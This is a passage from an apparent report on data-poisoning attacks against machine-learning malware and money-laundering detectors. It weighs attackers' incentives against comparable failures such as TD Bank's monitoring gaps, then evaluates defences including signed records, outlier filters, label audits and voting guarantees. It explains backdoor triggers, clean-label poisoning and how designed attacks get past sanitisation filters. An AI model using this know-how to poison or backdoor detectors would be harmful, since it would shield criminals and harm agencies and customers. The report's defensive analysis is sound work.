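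Poisoning is slower and less certain than using stolen credentials or disabling security software. The attacker has to prepare the data before the crime, get it past the vendor's or bank's checks, and wait for a new model, which may also be trained on enough fresh data to cancel the effect. An intruder with stolen credentials may not need to get malware past the detector until the last stage of an attack. Disabling the security software removes all its layers at once, while a poisoned model is only one layer. However, the attacker has to get into the network first, and the agency may notice that a computer has stopped reporting, whereas poisoning leaves the software running normally.

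The main advantage of a backdoor is that a criminal can use it repeatedly. Suppose altering ransomware to evade a detector takes one week per campaign, while each attempt to poison the detector takes 20 weeks and succeeds one time in ten. A working backdoor then takes 200 weeks of work on average, and saves time only if it lasts for more than 200 campaigns. If half of attempts succeeded, the threshold would be 40 campaigns. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a small gang has little reason to try. A group that supplies ransomware to many gangs has more reason, because one backdoor could protect all of its customers' attacks until the vendor removed it.

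States can wait longer than criminals, fund attempts that fail, and value an effect they may never use. Hershkovitz describes "dormant" poisoning, in which the corrupted behaviour appears only during a crisis. A state that wanted access to an agency's network in two years' time might accept a low chance of success if the attempt was cheap and hard to trace. The same delay makes poisoning almost useless to a launderer who has to move money this month.

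Insiders are the hardest case to assess. In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker who can already modify a detector doesn't need to attack its learning. An employee who controls the alert rules could simply exempt a gang's accounts. But an auditor might question the record of that exemption, whereas a false label looks like an ordinary mistake. Many employees who have no control over the detector can also close alerts. Treasury's report notes that trusted insiders are more likely than outsiders to have direct access to AI systems.

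Criminals value help from insiders. *When it's your employee who knows where the AML loopholes are*, the compliance company VinciWorks' account of a US indictment, describes an employee who allegedly invented senders' names and forged signatures on receipts so that accomplices could collect money in Mexico. According to the indictment, the scheme relied on knowing how the controls worked, so the employee had no need to corrupt a model.

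A bribed investigator could still poison a detector without intending to, because a wrongly closed alert can enter the next training set labeled "legitimate", as can a payment that evaded the detector. Small amounts of poisoned data may therefore enter as a side effect of bribery and evasion, whether or not anyone planned it. The argument that poisoning is too slow and uncertain overlooks this possibility, because it assumes that criminals have to choose poisoning over something simpler.

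## Operational damage judged from comparable failures

Nobody has measured the damage a poisoned government detector does, because there is no confirmed case of one. The best available evidence comes from failures with other causes. An undetected laundering payment does the same harm whether an attacker corrupted the model or the bank never monitored that kind of payment. Comparable failures can therefore show how long a fault lasts, what the system misses before it is fixed and how much work the repair takes. They don't show how likely poisoning is. Most also overstate the damage from poisoning, because a whole system failed rather than just the detection of one gang's activity.

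### Laundering that banks missed

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiring to launder money. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank did not automatically monitor about $18.3 trillion in transactions, or 92% of its transaction volume, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

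The causes were ordinary. In 2008 TD Bank installed its vendor's standard monitoring rules without considering whether they suited its business. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that the software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transfers, the electronic payments used for wages and bills. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings that went beyond its guilty plea.

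The $18.3 trillion includes ordinary payments such as wages and rent, while the $670 million covers only the laundering that investigators traced to three networks. The amount of laundering the bank missed lies somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 27,000.

The criminal case began outside the bank's monitoring system. ACAMS, an association for anti-money-laundering specialists, traces it to agents who watched cash couriers drive between bank branches in New York. Banking Dive reports that the investigation grew out of a 2021 case against Da Ying Sze, whom prosecutors accused of laundering at least $653 million in drug money. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns about the monitoring for years, but the bank had not fixed it.

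Part of this case comes close to data poisoning. One network gave TD Bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its deposits, and employees left the identity of the depositor, Sze, out of the required currency reports. FinCEN counts more than 500 such reports, covering over $400 million. The bribes therefore helped put misleading records into a government database. Nobody has shown that a model learned from those records, and the omissions were presumably meant to hide Sze from human readers.

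The TD Bank case shows that a gap in monitoring can last more than six years at a large bank under regular examination. It is weaker evidence about how much money is at stake in a poisoning attack, because a poisoned detector would still flag most other laundering. Auditors could find TD Bank's gap by listing the transaction types that it did not monitor, but that check would not reveal a poisoned detector that covers every transaction type and still misses one gang.

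A case at the brokerage Merrill resembles poisoning more closely. Merrill relied on software at its parent company, Bank of America, that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators opened only groups that scored 20 or more. Staff regularly sampled the groups below 20, and from at least April 2020 the samples indicated that some of these groups would lead to SARs if investigated, sometimes at a higher rate than groups above the threshold. The companies did not lower the threshold until December 2023, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), which Merrill settled without admitting the findings. The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

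Here the system worked for most cases but scored certain kinds of suspicious activity too low, which is also the goal of a targeted poisoning attack. Sampling below the threshold revealed the problem, but more than three years passed before anyone acted on it.

Software can also discard alerts before a person reads them. At Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, an automated triage system closed a very high percentage of alerts, including some it should have passed to staff. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, attributes this to faults in the system's logic, data and methodology. The bank neither admitted nor denied this. The order gives no amounts, so the case shows only that this kind of failure can happen.

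The next table adds two larger institutions. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes FinCEN's 2026 findings against UBS Financial Services. For Bank of America, *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026) gives the value of the late reports, and the OCC (2024) criticised the bank's alert thresholds.

| Institution | What failed | How long | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
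| TD Bank | Monitoring left out most transactions | Over six years | $18.3 trillion unmonitored, of which investigators traced more than $670 million to three laundering networks |
| Merrill | Staff did not investigate groups of alerts with low scores | At least April 2020 to December 2023 | Hundreds of millions of dollars in unreported suspicious activity |
| UBS Financial Services | Poor data management weakened checks on foreign-currency wires | Four years | 61,500 wires worth more than $10.5 billion, not properly monitored |
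| Bank of America | Staff did not escalate potentially suspicious activity | Years | Over $5 billion in suspicious transactions reported late |

The amounts measure different things and cannot be added up to a total for laundering. The durations are more useful, because three of the four failures lasted at least three and a half years and the fourth is described only as lasting "years". Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* reports Treasury's finding that Bank of America, too, relied heavily on law enforcement inquiries and other institutions' warnings to identify suspicious activity. Such warnings would also be a likely way for a bank to discover a poisoned detector, since they do not depend on the detector's scores.

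### False alarms and the review queue

Suppose a detector scores 10 million payments, of which 10,000 are illicit. Its recall is 80%, so it flags 8,000 illicit payments. It also flags 1% of the 9,990,000 lawful payments, or 99,900. Staff can review 50,000 of the resulting 107,900 alerts. If they choose at random, they can expect to find

50,000 × 8,000/107,900 ≈ 3,700 illicit payments

If poisoning doubles the false alarms, recall is still 80%, but the queue grows to 207,800 alerts and the same staff find only about 1,900 illicit payments. The table compares this with two other kinds of damage.

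| Condition of the detector | Illicit payments flagged | Lawful payments flagged | Illicit payments that staff find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8,000 | 99,900 | About 3,707 |
| False alarms double | 8,000 | 199,800 | About 1,925 |
| Recall halves | 4,000 | 99,900 | About 1,925 |
| Passes all 50 payments of one gang | 7,960 | 99,900 | About 3,690 |

Doubling the number of false alarms lowers the proportion of illicit payments in the queue as much as halving recall does, so an attacker can sabotage the system without making the detector miss anything.

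In the last row, the clean detector would have flagged 40 of the gang's 50 payments, and staff would have found about 19 of them, but with the poisoned detector they find none. The total number of successful investigations falls by only 17. The random choice of alerts already makes that total vary by about 43 (one standard deviation) between batches, so nobody could spot this attack by tracking it.

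Staff who review the highest-scoring alerts first would do better than this example suggests if the extra false alarms receive low scores, but worse if the attacker can push false alarms to the top of the queue. Hiring more staff could also make up the loss. To find 3,707 illicit payments in the longer queue, staff would have to review about 96,000 alerts instead of 50,000, which would take an extra 23,000 hours at half an hour per alert.

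TD Bank is an example of a bank with more alerts than its staff could handle. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts and left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year. The following year, its global head of AML responded to concerns about resources partly by proposing to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor", as quoted by FinCEN. The bank brought in contractors, but employees complained that the contractors' poor work created more confusion.

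Clearing the alerts then moved the delay to the team that closed suspicious customers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion. FinCEN attributes the backlogs mainly to understaffing, so the case shows only that an overloaded queue can lead managers to lower their standards and can delay action even on customers whom investigators have already identified. A sudden flood of false alarms might get a faster response than a years-long staff shortage.

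### Customers wrongly treated as suspects

False alarms also harm the people they wrongly flag. If a bank freezes an innocent customer's account, a person may be unable to pay rent, or a small firm unable to pay its workers. An alert does not normally freeze an account by itself, but more false alarms will tend to lead to more wrongful freezes.

Harm to customers can grow faster than the number of false alarms. Suppose the bank in the example freezes the accounts behind one in fifty alerts until staff have reviewed them, each alert concerns a different account, and staff review 50,000 alerts a month. With the clean detector, about 2,000 innocent customers lose access to their accounts for an average of 1.1 months. If false alarms double, about 4,000 innocent customers lose access for an average of 2.1 months because the review queue is longer, so the total time without access nearly quadruples.

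Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The state recovered money from many of them by taking part of their wages or their tax refunds. When it rechecked about 22,000 accusations that the system had made without human involvement, it found 93% of them wrong. Badly designed rules caused the errors. The case suggests that a government system can harm many people before anyone corrects it, especially if nobody reviews its decisions.

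Michigan's claimants could contest the accusations they received, but a bank customer may never learn that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists, and so has little chance to correct it. A bank can limit the damage by choosing milder measures than closing the account. FinCEN notes in the TD Bank order that closer monitoring or restrictions on certain products may sometimes be enough to control the risk.

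### Ransomware attacks on governments

Recent ransomware attacks provide the closest comparison for the damage caused by malware that a detector misses. In Nevada, a state employee accidentally downloaded an infected copy of a system administration tool on 14 May 2025, which installed a hidden way into the network, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The state discovered the attack in late August, more than three months later.

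Nevada's outages lasted 28 days. The Record reports that government offices closed for several days, several agencies' phones and websites went down, and the departments of health, motor vehicles and public safety were among the worst affected. More than 60 agencies helped respond. Nevada paid no ransom, but it spent $1.3 million on outside help, which its insurance covered, and about $211,000 on overtime. A security executive doubted that these figures included the economic cost of the downtime. They don't include the time that residents lost.

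Costa Rica suffered a wider disruption in 2022. The Conti ransomware gang attacked the finance ministry in April and disabled its tax and customs systems, which stayed offline into June. The president declared a national emergency in May. At the end of that month, a second gang attacked the public health service, and hospitals had to work on paper. The total cost is unconfirmed. The attacks show that losing a few central systems can disrupt trade and health care across a country, but they are closer to the worst case than to an ordinary incident.

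Attacks on small governments are often easier to contain. Lancaster, Ohio, took its city computers offline after ransomware alerts on 6 August 2026. *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* (Topping, 2026) reports that the attack delayed card payments but did not directly affect emergency calls, water or phones. The city had not fully recovered by 28 August. In Fort Scott, Kansas, officials shut City Hall and the core network after a ransomware attack. *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack* (Topping, 2026) reports that public safety and industrial control systems ran on isolated networks and kept working, and that the city restored its systems by 23 August.

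Ransom payments are the best-documented cost of ransomware across the economy. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) puts reported payments in those three years at more than $2.1 billion. The law firm Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025) adds that the data came from 7,395 filings about 4,194 incidents, an average of about $500,000 per incident. Payments peaked at $1.1 billion in 2023. The total covers private companies as well as governments. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) notes that it includes only reported crimes. The total also omits recovery costs, so Nevada's attack would add nothing to it.

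None of these attacks is known to have involved poisoning, and the full losses should not count as its cost. Poisoning matters only to the extent that it lets through attacks that other controls would have stopped. A rough formula is

added loss = attempts × (success rate with poisoning − success rate without it) × loss per successful attack

In the earlier example of a layered product, 29.4% of a gang's malware got past both the poisoned model and the second layer. If a clean model passed only 5% of the malware, 1.5% would get past both. At Nevada's direct cost of about $1.5 million, poisoning would then raise the expected loss per attempt from about $23,000 to $441,000. The 5% and the strength of the second layer are both invented, but the calculation shows why an agency with a strong second layer loses much less from a poisoned detector than one without it. If a gang could already evade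 the clean detector nine times out of ten, poisoning would add little to the expected loss.

### What a faulty security update can do

Security software can also do damage by disrupting legitimate work. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update describing suspicious behaviour for its software to detect. The update supplied 21 pieces of information, but the software was built to handle 20. The mismatch made the software try to read memory it should not have used, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and emergency call centres lost the use of computer systems.

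CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. Six days later, the company said its software was working again on over 97% of the Windows computers that used it.

The outage is strong evidence that a vendor's mistake can reach many agencies before any of them has time to test it. It is much weaker evidence of the form that damage from poisoning would take, because a poisoned model produces wrong scores and would not normally crash the computer. A McAfee error from April 2010 is more similar. An update to the company's antivirus software wrongly flagged a core Windows file as a virus, and many computers running Windows XP restarted repeatedly. Poisoning that made a detector classify an essential program as malicious could have a similar effect if the product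 removed files automatically.

Both failures were obvious within minutes, so the vendors withdrew the updates the same day. A backdoor would not interrupt anyone's work, so the poisoned model might remain in use for months.

### Finding when the data went bad

Recovery begins with finding out when the corruption started. If the vendor or agency has kept dated copies of its models, staff can test them on the malware or payments that the current model wrongly passed. With 24 monthly versions, they can test the middle one first and halve the range each time, which takes at most five tests. The earliest version that fails shows roughly when the corruption started, and staff can then check which data entered the training set between that version and the one before it.

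This works only if staff know what the model misses. If they have found ransomware with a trigger, they can run it through every old version of the model, but if they have only a general suspicion, they have nothing to test. Gradual poisoning is harder to date because each retraining may lower the scores of a gang's payments only slightly, with no clear change at any single version.

Evidence can also be lost over time. In the system Merrill used, alerts "retired" if they had not led to an investigation after 13 months. If an FIU or bank deleted old scores and closed alerts on a similar schedule, it could not reconstruct what a model had decided during a failure like TD Bank's. The faults in the bank cases went uncorrected for several years, which suggests keeping these records for that long.

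### Restoring and retraining the model

The quickest repair is to restore the last clean version of the data and model, but an attacker may try to prevent this. Nevada's intruder deleted backups before encrypting the state's servers, and an intruder with access to a training store could similarly corrupt or delete the older data and models. A copy that nobody can change from the main network is much safer, but it also has to predate the attack. After an intrusion of more than three months, like Nevada's, a month of daily backups would contain no clean copy.

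An old model also misses newer crimes. In the payment example, suppose a model's recall on current laundering falls by one percentage point for every month without retraining. A version from six months ago would have a recall of 74% instead of 80%, so with the same number of false alarms, staff would find about 260 fewer illicit payments in each batch of 10 million. The gang's poison made them miss only about 19. If staff understand the attack well enough, they may do better to keep the current model for a few weeks and add a hand-written rule for that gang's pattern. This is risky if they do not know what else the poison hides.

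Retraining takes longer because staff have to remove the bad examples, correct false labels and test the new model before using it. For a tree-based detector, the computation costs much less than paying analysts to decide whether closed alerts were really laundering, which may require reopening the original cases. If a language model was poisoned during pretraining, the agency cannot retrain it and depends on the developer to fix it.

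Banks' experience suggests that organisational delays can last longer than the technical work. TD Bank expected to finish upgrading its monitoring software by October 2017 but took until December 2019, and meanwhile it stopped changing its detection rules. It then decided to consider a replacement, which it began to introduce only in August 2024. UBS Financial Services changed its monitoring in 2021, but the system did not work properly until 2023. Both cases involved much larger changes than retraining a model, so they are a poor guide to how long a repair would take. TD Bank's case still shows the danger of freezing detection rules while a project runs late.

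### Rechecking past decisions and evidence

Repairing a poisoned detector does not correct its past decisions. Bank regulators already have a procedure for this, the SAR look-back, in which an independent consultant searches past transactions for activity the bank should have reported. FinCEN required one at TD Bank. Merrill and Bank of America reviewed old groups of alerts that had scored below the threshold, and Merrill filed numerous SARs as a result.

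Under its order for Community Federal Savings Bank, the OCC first considers the consultant's qualifications and the review's method, scope and timetable. The consultant then looks for unreported activity and checks whether existing suspicious activity reports (SARs) need correction. The final report lists the accounts that need more investigation, the SARs to file or amend, and all the consultant's advice that the bank rejected, with the bank's reasons. The OCC can extend the review to other subjects or periods.

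After a poisoning attack, staff could start a look-back by rescoring old payments with the repaired model. Suppose the poisoned model was in use for six months at 10 million payments a month, and the two models' results differ for one payment in a thousand. Staff would have 60,000 payments to recheck, more than they could review in a month, and new alerts would keep arriving. Launderers can move the money during the delay. TD Bank first reported a large investment fraud in 2021, after an inquiry from law enforcement, but those reports covered only about 1% of the suspicious activity. It reported nearly all the transactions in 2024, more than six years after the activity began.

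An FIU would have to trace corrections further, because other agencies import copies of FinCEN's data. Correcting the central record would not be enough if an agency kept working from an old copy. An agency that had trained its own detector on the false records would also have to retrain it.

Evidence in criminal cases would probably remain more reliable than the model's scores, because poisoning a detector does not change bank statements or testimony. But prosecutors might have to re-examine a search warrant or account freeze that relied on a score, and tell the defence about the fault. Investigators should also return to inquiries they closed because the detector found nothing.

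On a network, rechecking means looking for intruders the detector let in. Staff can rescan stored files with the repaired model and search old logs for signs of intrusion, if they kept the files and logs. Restoring the model does not remove intruders who are already inside, and Nevada's case shows that they can remain for months.

### Manual checks and fallback procedures

Random checks of payments that raised no alert can uncover broad failures, as the samples of low-scoring alerts did at Merrill, but they are much less likely to reveal a small targeted attack. The clean detector in the payment example leaves about 9.9 million payments unflagged, of which 2,000 are illicit. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about two of the illicit ones. If the poisoned detector passed all 50 of one gang's payments, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. Staff could improve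 the odds by sampling more heavily from risky kinds of payment, or from those that an older model would have flagged. Hand-written rules also help, but only if somebody already knows the pattern.

Manual procedures can keep essential work going at a slower pace when systems are down. In November 2026, dispatchers in Vermont switched to backup procedures after a possible cyber incident disabled their software. According to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026), officials said that emergency calls were unaffected, though several police departments lost online reporting. Alabama's nursing board switched to paper applications after an incident on 1 September, just as more than 80,000 nurses were entering a renewal period. DysruptionHub's *Alabama Board of Nursing cyber incident disrupts licensing statewide* (2026) reports that hospitals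 still faced hiring delays. Neither report describes the incident as ransomware.

An agency can plan for the loss of its malware detector by isolating critical networks and allowing only approved programs to run. A bank has no comparable fallback for transaction monitoring, because its staff cannot review 10 million payments. It can keep a simple set of rules ready to use while engineers retrain the model. The rules will catch less, but they are better than no monitoring.

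## Tests of defences

Some filters stop most of the poisoning attacks that researchers have tried on malware and network detectors. The filters work less well against attackers who know about them. Official guidance recommends many other measures without evidence of how well they stop poisoning.

| Defence | When it acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, checksums, vetted contributors | Before data enters the training set | Recommended in official guidance, without tests |
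| Outlier filters and label audits | Before training | Tested on malware, network traffic, text and images |
| Votes among models trained on separate data | During training and use | Proved mathematically and tested on images |
| Filters on participants' updates | During joint training | Tested on network traffic and images |
| Retesting the model on each malware family | After training | Tested on malware |
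| Comparison with an older model, human review, rollback | After training | Reasoned or recommended; tests against poisoning are unconfirmed |

It is unconfirmed whether anyone has tested these defences on payments that include laundering. Training a detector on attacked payment graphs, as described earlier, protects it against evasion, not poisoning.

### Signed records and vetted contributors

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. A tailoring guide from the US Department of Defense sets out security requirements for AI systems and lists priorities for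 cybersecurity staff and data scientists. It is unconfirmed whether the NSA and its partners have updated their guidance since May 2025.

Much of the advice is about proving that nobody has altered the data. A cryptographic hash, or checksum, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single label produces a different code, so staff who recalculate it before training can detect the change. An intruder who can edit the file might also replace the stored code. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, though anyone can check it.

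The NSA guidance advises agencies to sign the original data and to have each person who changes a record sign the change. The changes go into a ledger in which no one can rewrite old entries. Staff check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole database.

These measures would catch the intruder who changes the labels on 25 stored ransomware samples. They would not catch a bribed investigator who closes an alert on the import firm, because the investigator's signature on the false label is genuine. They would also miss a clean-label attack, because the attacker did submit those files and the labels are correct. The guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed notes on where a photograph or document came from. They help to establish authenticity but cannot show that the content is true. The ledger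 is more useful after an attack, because if the police arrest the investigator, the bank can list and recheck every label that person signed.

Vetting contributors addresses the problem that signatures do not solve. The guidance tells agencies to use authoritative sources where possible and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this assurance, because a supplier can honestly certify a data set that contains a backdoor nobody has found. For material from the open web, the guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many sites. This works only if the sites are independent, unlike the antivirus companies that copied each other's verdicts.

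A threat feed could also limit how many files each contributor supplies. The backdoor experiments on EMBER needed 6,000 poisoned files, so with a limit of 100 files per account, an attacker would need 60 accounts. This would hinder an attacker somewhat if the feed verifies members' identities, but very little if anyone can register with an email address.

### Filters that remove outliers

The NSA guidance recommends removing statistically unusual examples before every training run. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. The theory and the language-model experiments cast doubt on this second defence, because in both, a fixed number of poisoned examples could be enough for an attack to succeed regardless of the amount of clean data.

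Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that judge in different ways whether an example is unusual:

- its distance from the average of its class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two classes' averages;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits it;
- how far it departs from the main patterns of variation in the data;
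- its distance from its nearest neighbours.

None of the older attacks tested got past these data filters, but three newly designed attacks did. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%.

The attacks exploit two weaknesses. The first is that a few examples can too easily distort some filters. For example, a filter that removes any file far from its fifth-nearest neighbour would remove one strange file but keep six identical strange files, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. The second is that other filters, such as the one based on class averages, change little when a few points are added, so the attacker can look for the most harmful examples that stay within the filter's limits, as in the earlier example where engineers discarded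 every value above 10.

Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can put all the poison at a few distinct points, only two for some standard classifiers, without making it less effective. Removing duplicates, which the NSA guidance recommends for other reasons, might weaken such an attack, though an attacker could get around this by varying the copies slightly. They also found that a common training setting that limits the influence of single examples can make this kind of attack more damaging, because the model is less able to fit the poisoned points as exceptions.

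These figures are close to a worst case. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The models were linear, and the attack aimed to degrade performance generally, which an operator would notice. The poison only had to get past automatic rules, and a human expert might have spotted some of it. The experiments still show that a filter's success against attacks not designed to evade it is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who expects it. Similarly, in the trigger-value study, the same filter found all of the poison or none of it depending on the values the attacker chose.

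### A filter built for security data

Most defences against backdoors come from image recognition and are poorly suited to security data. Many need a clean data set, which is expensive to build when specialists have to examine every file. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tests one such method on a botnet detector. The method makes a neural network forget what it has learned, then retrains it on trusted data. Trusted data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not stop it completely. For a training set the size of EMBER's, 5% would mean vetting 30,000 files.

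Their own method needs no trusted data. It relies on the fact that a clean-label attacker can only poison examples labelled "benign", and that an effective trigger has to use features that matter to the model. The program works in steps:

1. It picks the most informative features, 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for malware.
2. It groups the benign examples by those features. Poisoned examples share the trigger's values, so they tend to fall into the same few small groups.
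3. It assumes that the largest group is clean and trains a model on that group and all the malicious examples.
4. It adds the groups that this model fits best, retrains, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of the groups.
5. It discards the remaining groups, or "patches" them by overwriting their most important features with values from accepted examples.

The table shows the share of malicious items carrying the trigger that got past a tree-based detector.

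| Data | Poisoning rate | No defence | Suspicious groups discarded | Suspicious groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 11% |
| Botnet traffic | 1% | 88% | Under 1% | 10% |
| Botnet traffic | 2% | 86% | 0% | 9% |
| Malware (EMBER) | 0.5% | 25% | 6% | 26% |
| Malware (EMBER) | 1% | 34% | 7% | 25% |
| Malware (EMBER) | 2% | 59% | 21% | 68% |

Discarding worked well on both kinds of data. Patching worked on traffic but not on malware. At a 2% poisoning rate, patching let more malware through than no defence did. A different rule chose suspicious groups by how sharply the model's fit to a group changed after it trained on that group. This rule cut the 21% to 6%, but on traffic it left the attack fairly successful. An operator who does not know which attack to expect would struggle to choose between the two rules.

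Discarding groups also removes harmless examples, including unusual ones the model needs to learn from. The malware detector flagged about 2.1% of harmless files after discarding, compared with about 1.6% after patching. That is roughly 5,000 more false alarms per million harmless files, and Severi and colleagues stress that security companies tolerate very few false alarms.

These are the best results available for this kind of detector, but some of the researchers had also designed the attacks, and the team did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. They suggest that such an attacker could build the trigger partly from unimportant features so that the poisoned files no longer group together, though they expect this to weaken the attack. The method would also miss poisoned examples labelled "malicious", such as the broken ransomware variants on VirusTotal, because it treats all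 examples with that label as unpoisoned.

### Auditing the labels

False labels need a different check. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes only labels. It relabelled 1,500 of 50,000 photographs (3%), and the trained model then mistook 99.7% of trucks for deer when the picture contained a faint pattern.

An audit looks for examples that resemble another class more than their own. Whether it works depends mainly on how it measures resemblance. Many audits use features learned by the suspect model, but training has already adjusted those features to fit the false labels. When the attack targeted dogs and cats, an audit using such features had an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. The same audit had an AUC of 0.97 with features from a public image model that was not trained on those labels.

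Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious examples and retrained. Their best audit removed 6% of the photographs and cut the attack's success rate on trucks from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, an established alternative, cut it to 1.0% but deleted 20% of every class. An agency with only 100 known laundering cases would struggle to do without 20 of them. On dogs and cats, which look more alike, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time after the audit and 51% after SPECTRE, compared with 6% for a model trained on correct labels.

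A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On dogs and cats, another audit had a slightly higher AUC (0.959 against 0.951), but the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining, compared with 26% for the audit with the lower AUC. Audits delete examples from the top of the suspicion ranking, whereas AUC mostly reflects the easy cases further down. An agency comparing audits should therefore retrain the detector on the data each one keeps and measure the attack again.

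The best audit was also the easiest to evade. It found only 1.4% of the flipped labels when the attacker knew how it worked and chose which labels to flip accordingly. A cruder audit, which counts how many of an example's neighbours have a different label, found 58.5% of the same flips.

These results come from one set of photographs, which the public image model could already classify very well. There may be no equally good source of features for payments and program files. The same principle should still apply, so a bank that distrusts an investigator's labels should not check them with a detector trained on those labels.

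### Guarantees from voting

Because filters can miss poisoned examples, another approach limits how much each training example can change the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into slices, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a slice based on the example's own content, so adding or removing one example affects only one slice and can change at most one vote.

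Suppose 101 models vote on a file, and 70 call it malicious and 31 benign. If an attacker changes 19 votes, the result is 51 to 50 and the file is still blocked. With 20 changed votes it is 50 to 51, and the file passes. The guarantee for this file therefore covers any 19 added or removed examples, however cleverly the attacker chooses them. In general, when the leading answer has *a* votes and the other has *b*, the vote is safe against

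(*a* − *b*)/2 changes, rounded down

with a small adjustment for ties. Editing an existing record counts as two changes, because the edited version may land in a different slice, so this file is safe against only nine edits. If only labels can be false, Levine and Feizi assign slices without looking at the label, and each flip then costs one vote.

The strength of the guarantee varies from file to file. A vote of 52 to 49 survives one change but not two, so an attacker would prefer to target files with close votes. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. If 70 of the 101 models wrongly call a file benign, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer too.

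Voting also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning. That condition failed in the botnet experiments by Severi and colleagues, where one of the triggers misled a neural network even when the training data was clean.

Splitting the data among many models lowers accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of it. On handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against the addition or removal of more than 500 images in a training set of 60,000. In a version for false labels, they guaranteed half of the answers against more than 600 changed labels and kept accuracy above 93%, compared with about 99% for ordinary models. On small colour photographs, the guarantee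 for half of the images covered only nine changes in 50,000, using 250 models that each learned from about 200 photographs.

Splitting training data among many models is a much weaker defence when the crime is rare. If a bank has 100 known laundering payments and trains 101 models, each gets about one. Even the 5,200 laundering payments in IBM's smaller data set would give each model only about 51. The attacks on malware detectors were also far larger than these guarantees allow. Even if all the models agreed, resisting 6,000 poisoned files would take more than 12,000 models, and each would learn from about 50 of EMBER's 600,000 files.

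*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several models, a change that Severi and colleagues call a modest improvement. Much larger gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting methods built on the most data-efficient learner are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its unproved conjecture holds.

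It is unconfirmed whether anyone has tested these guarantees on malware or financial data. Severi and colleagues consider methods with these guarantees unusable in security products because they cause too many false alarms. They also mention Nested Training, a related method without a guarantee, which finds suspect examples using models trained on different subsets of the data. Researchers have applied it to malware and network detectors, but it was resource-intensive and made the detectors less accurate.

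The NSA guidance also recommends combining several models, on the grounds that poisoned data may affect only some of them. This holds only if the models are trained on different data.

### Filters for joint training

The same guidance lists federated learning as a way to protect privacy. But the server in federated learning has no access to the banks' data, so it cannot sanitise the data and can only check the update each bank sends.

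Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, tested a defence in which the server learns what honest updates look like during the first 5 to 15 rounds, then rejects updates that differ too much. The tests used two sets of network traffic and 50 participants, up to a quarter of whom relabelled one class of traffic as another. With a quarter dishonest and five opening rounds, the jointly trained model recognised 77% of the targeted class on the first data set with GShield, and less than 1% with any of four older defences. On the second, it recognised 84% with GShield and 53 to 60% with the others. Overall F1 scores there were all between 0.96 and 0.98, so an operator who looked only at those would have missed the difference.

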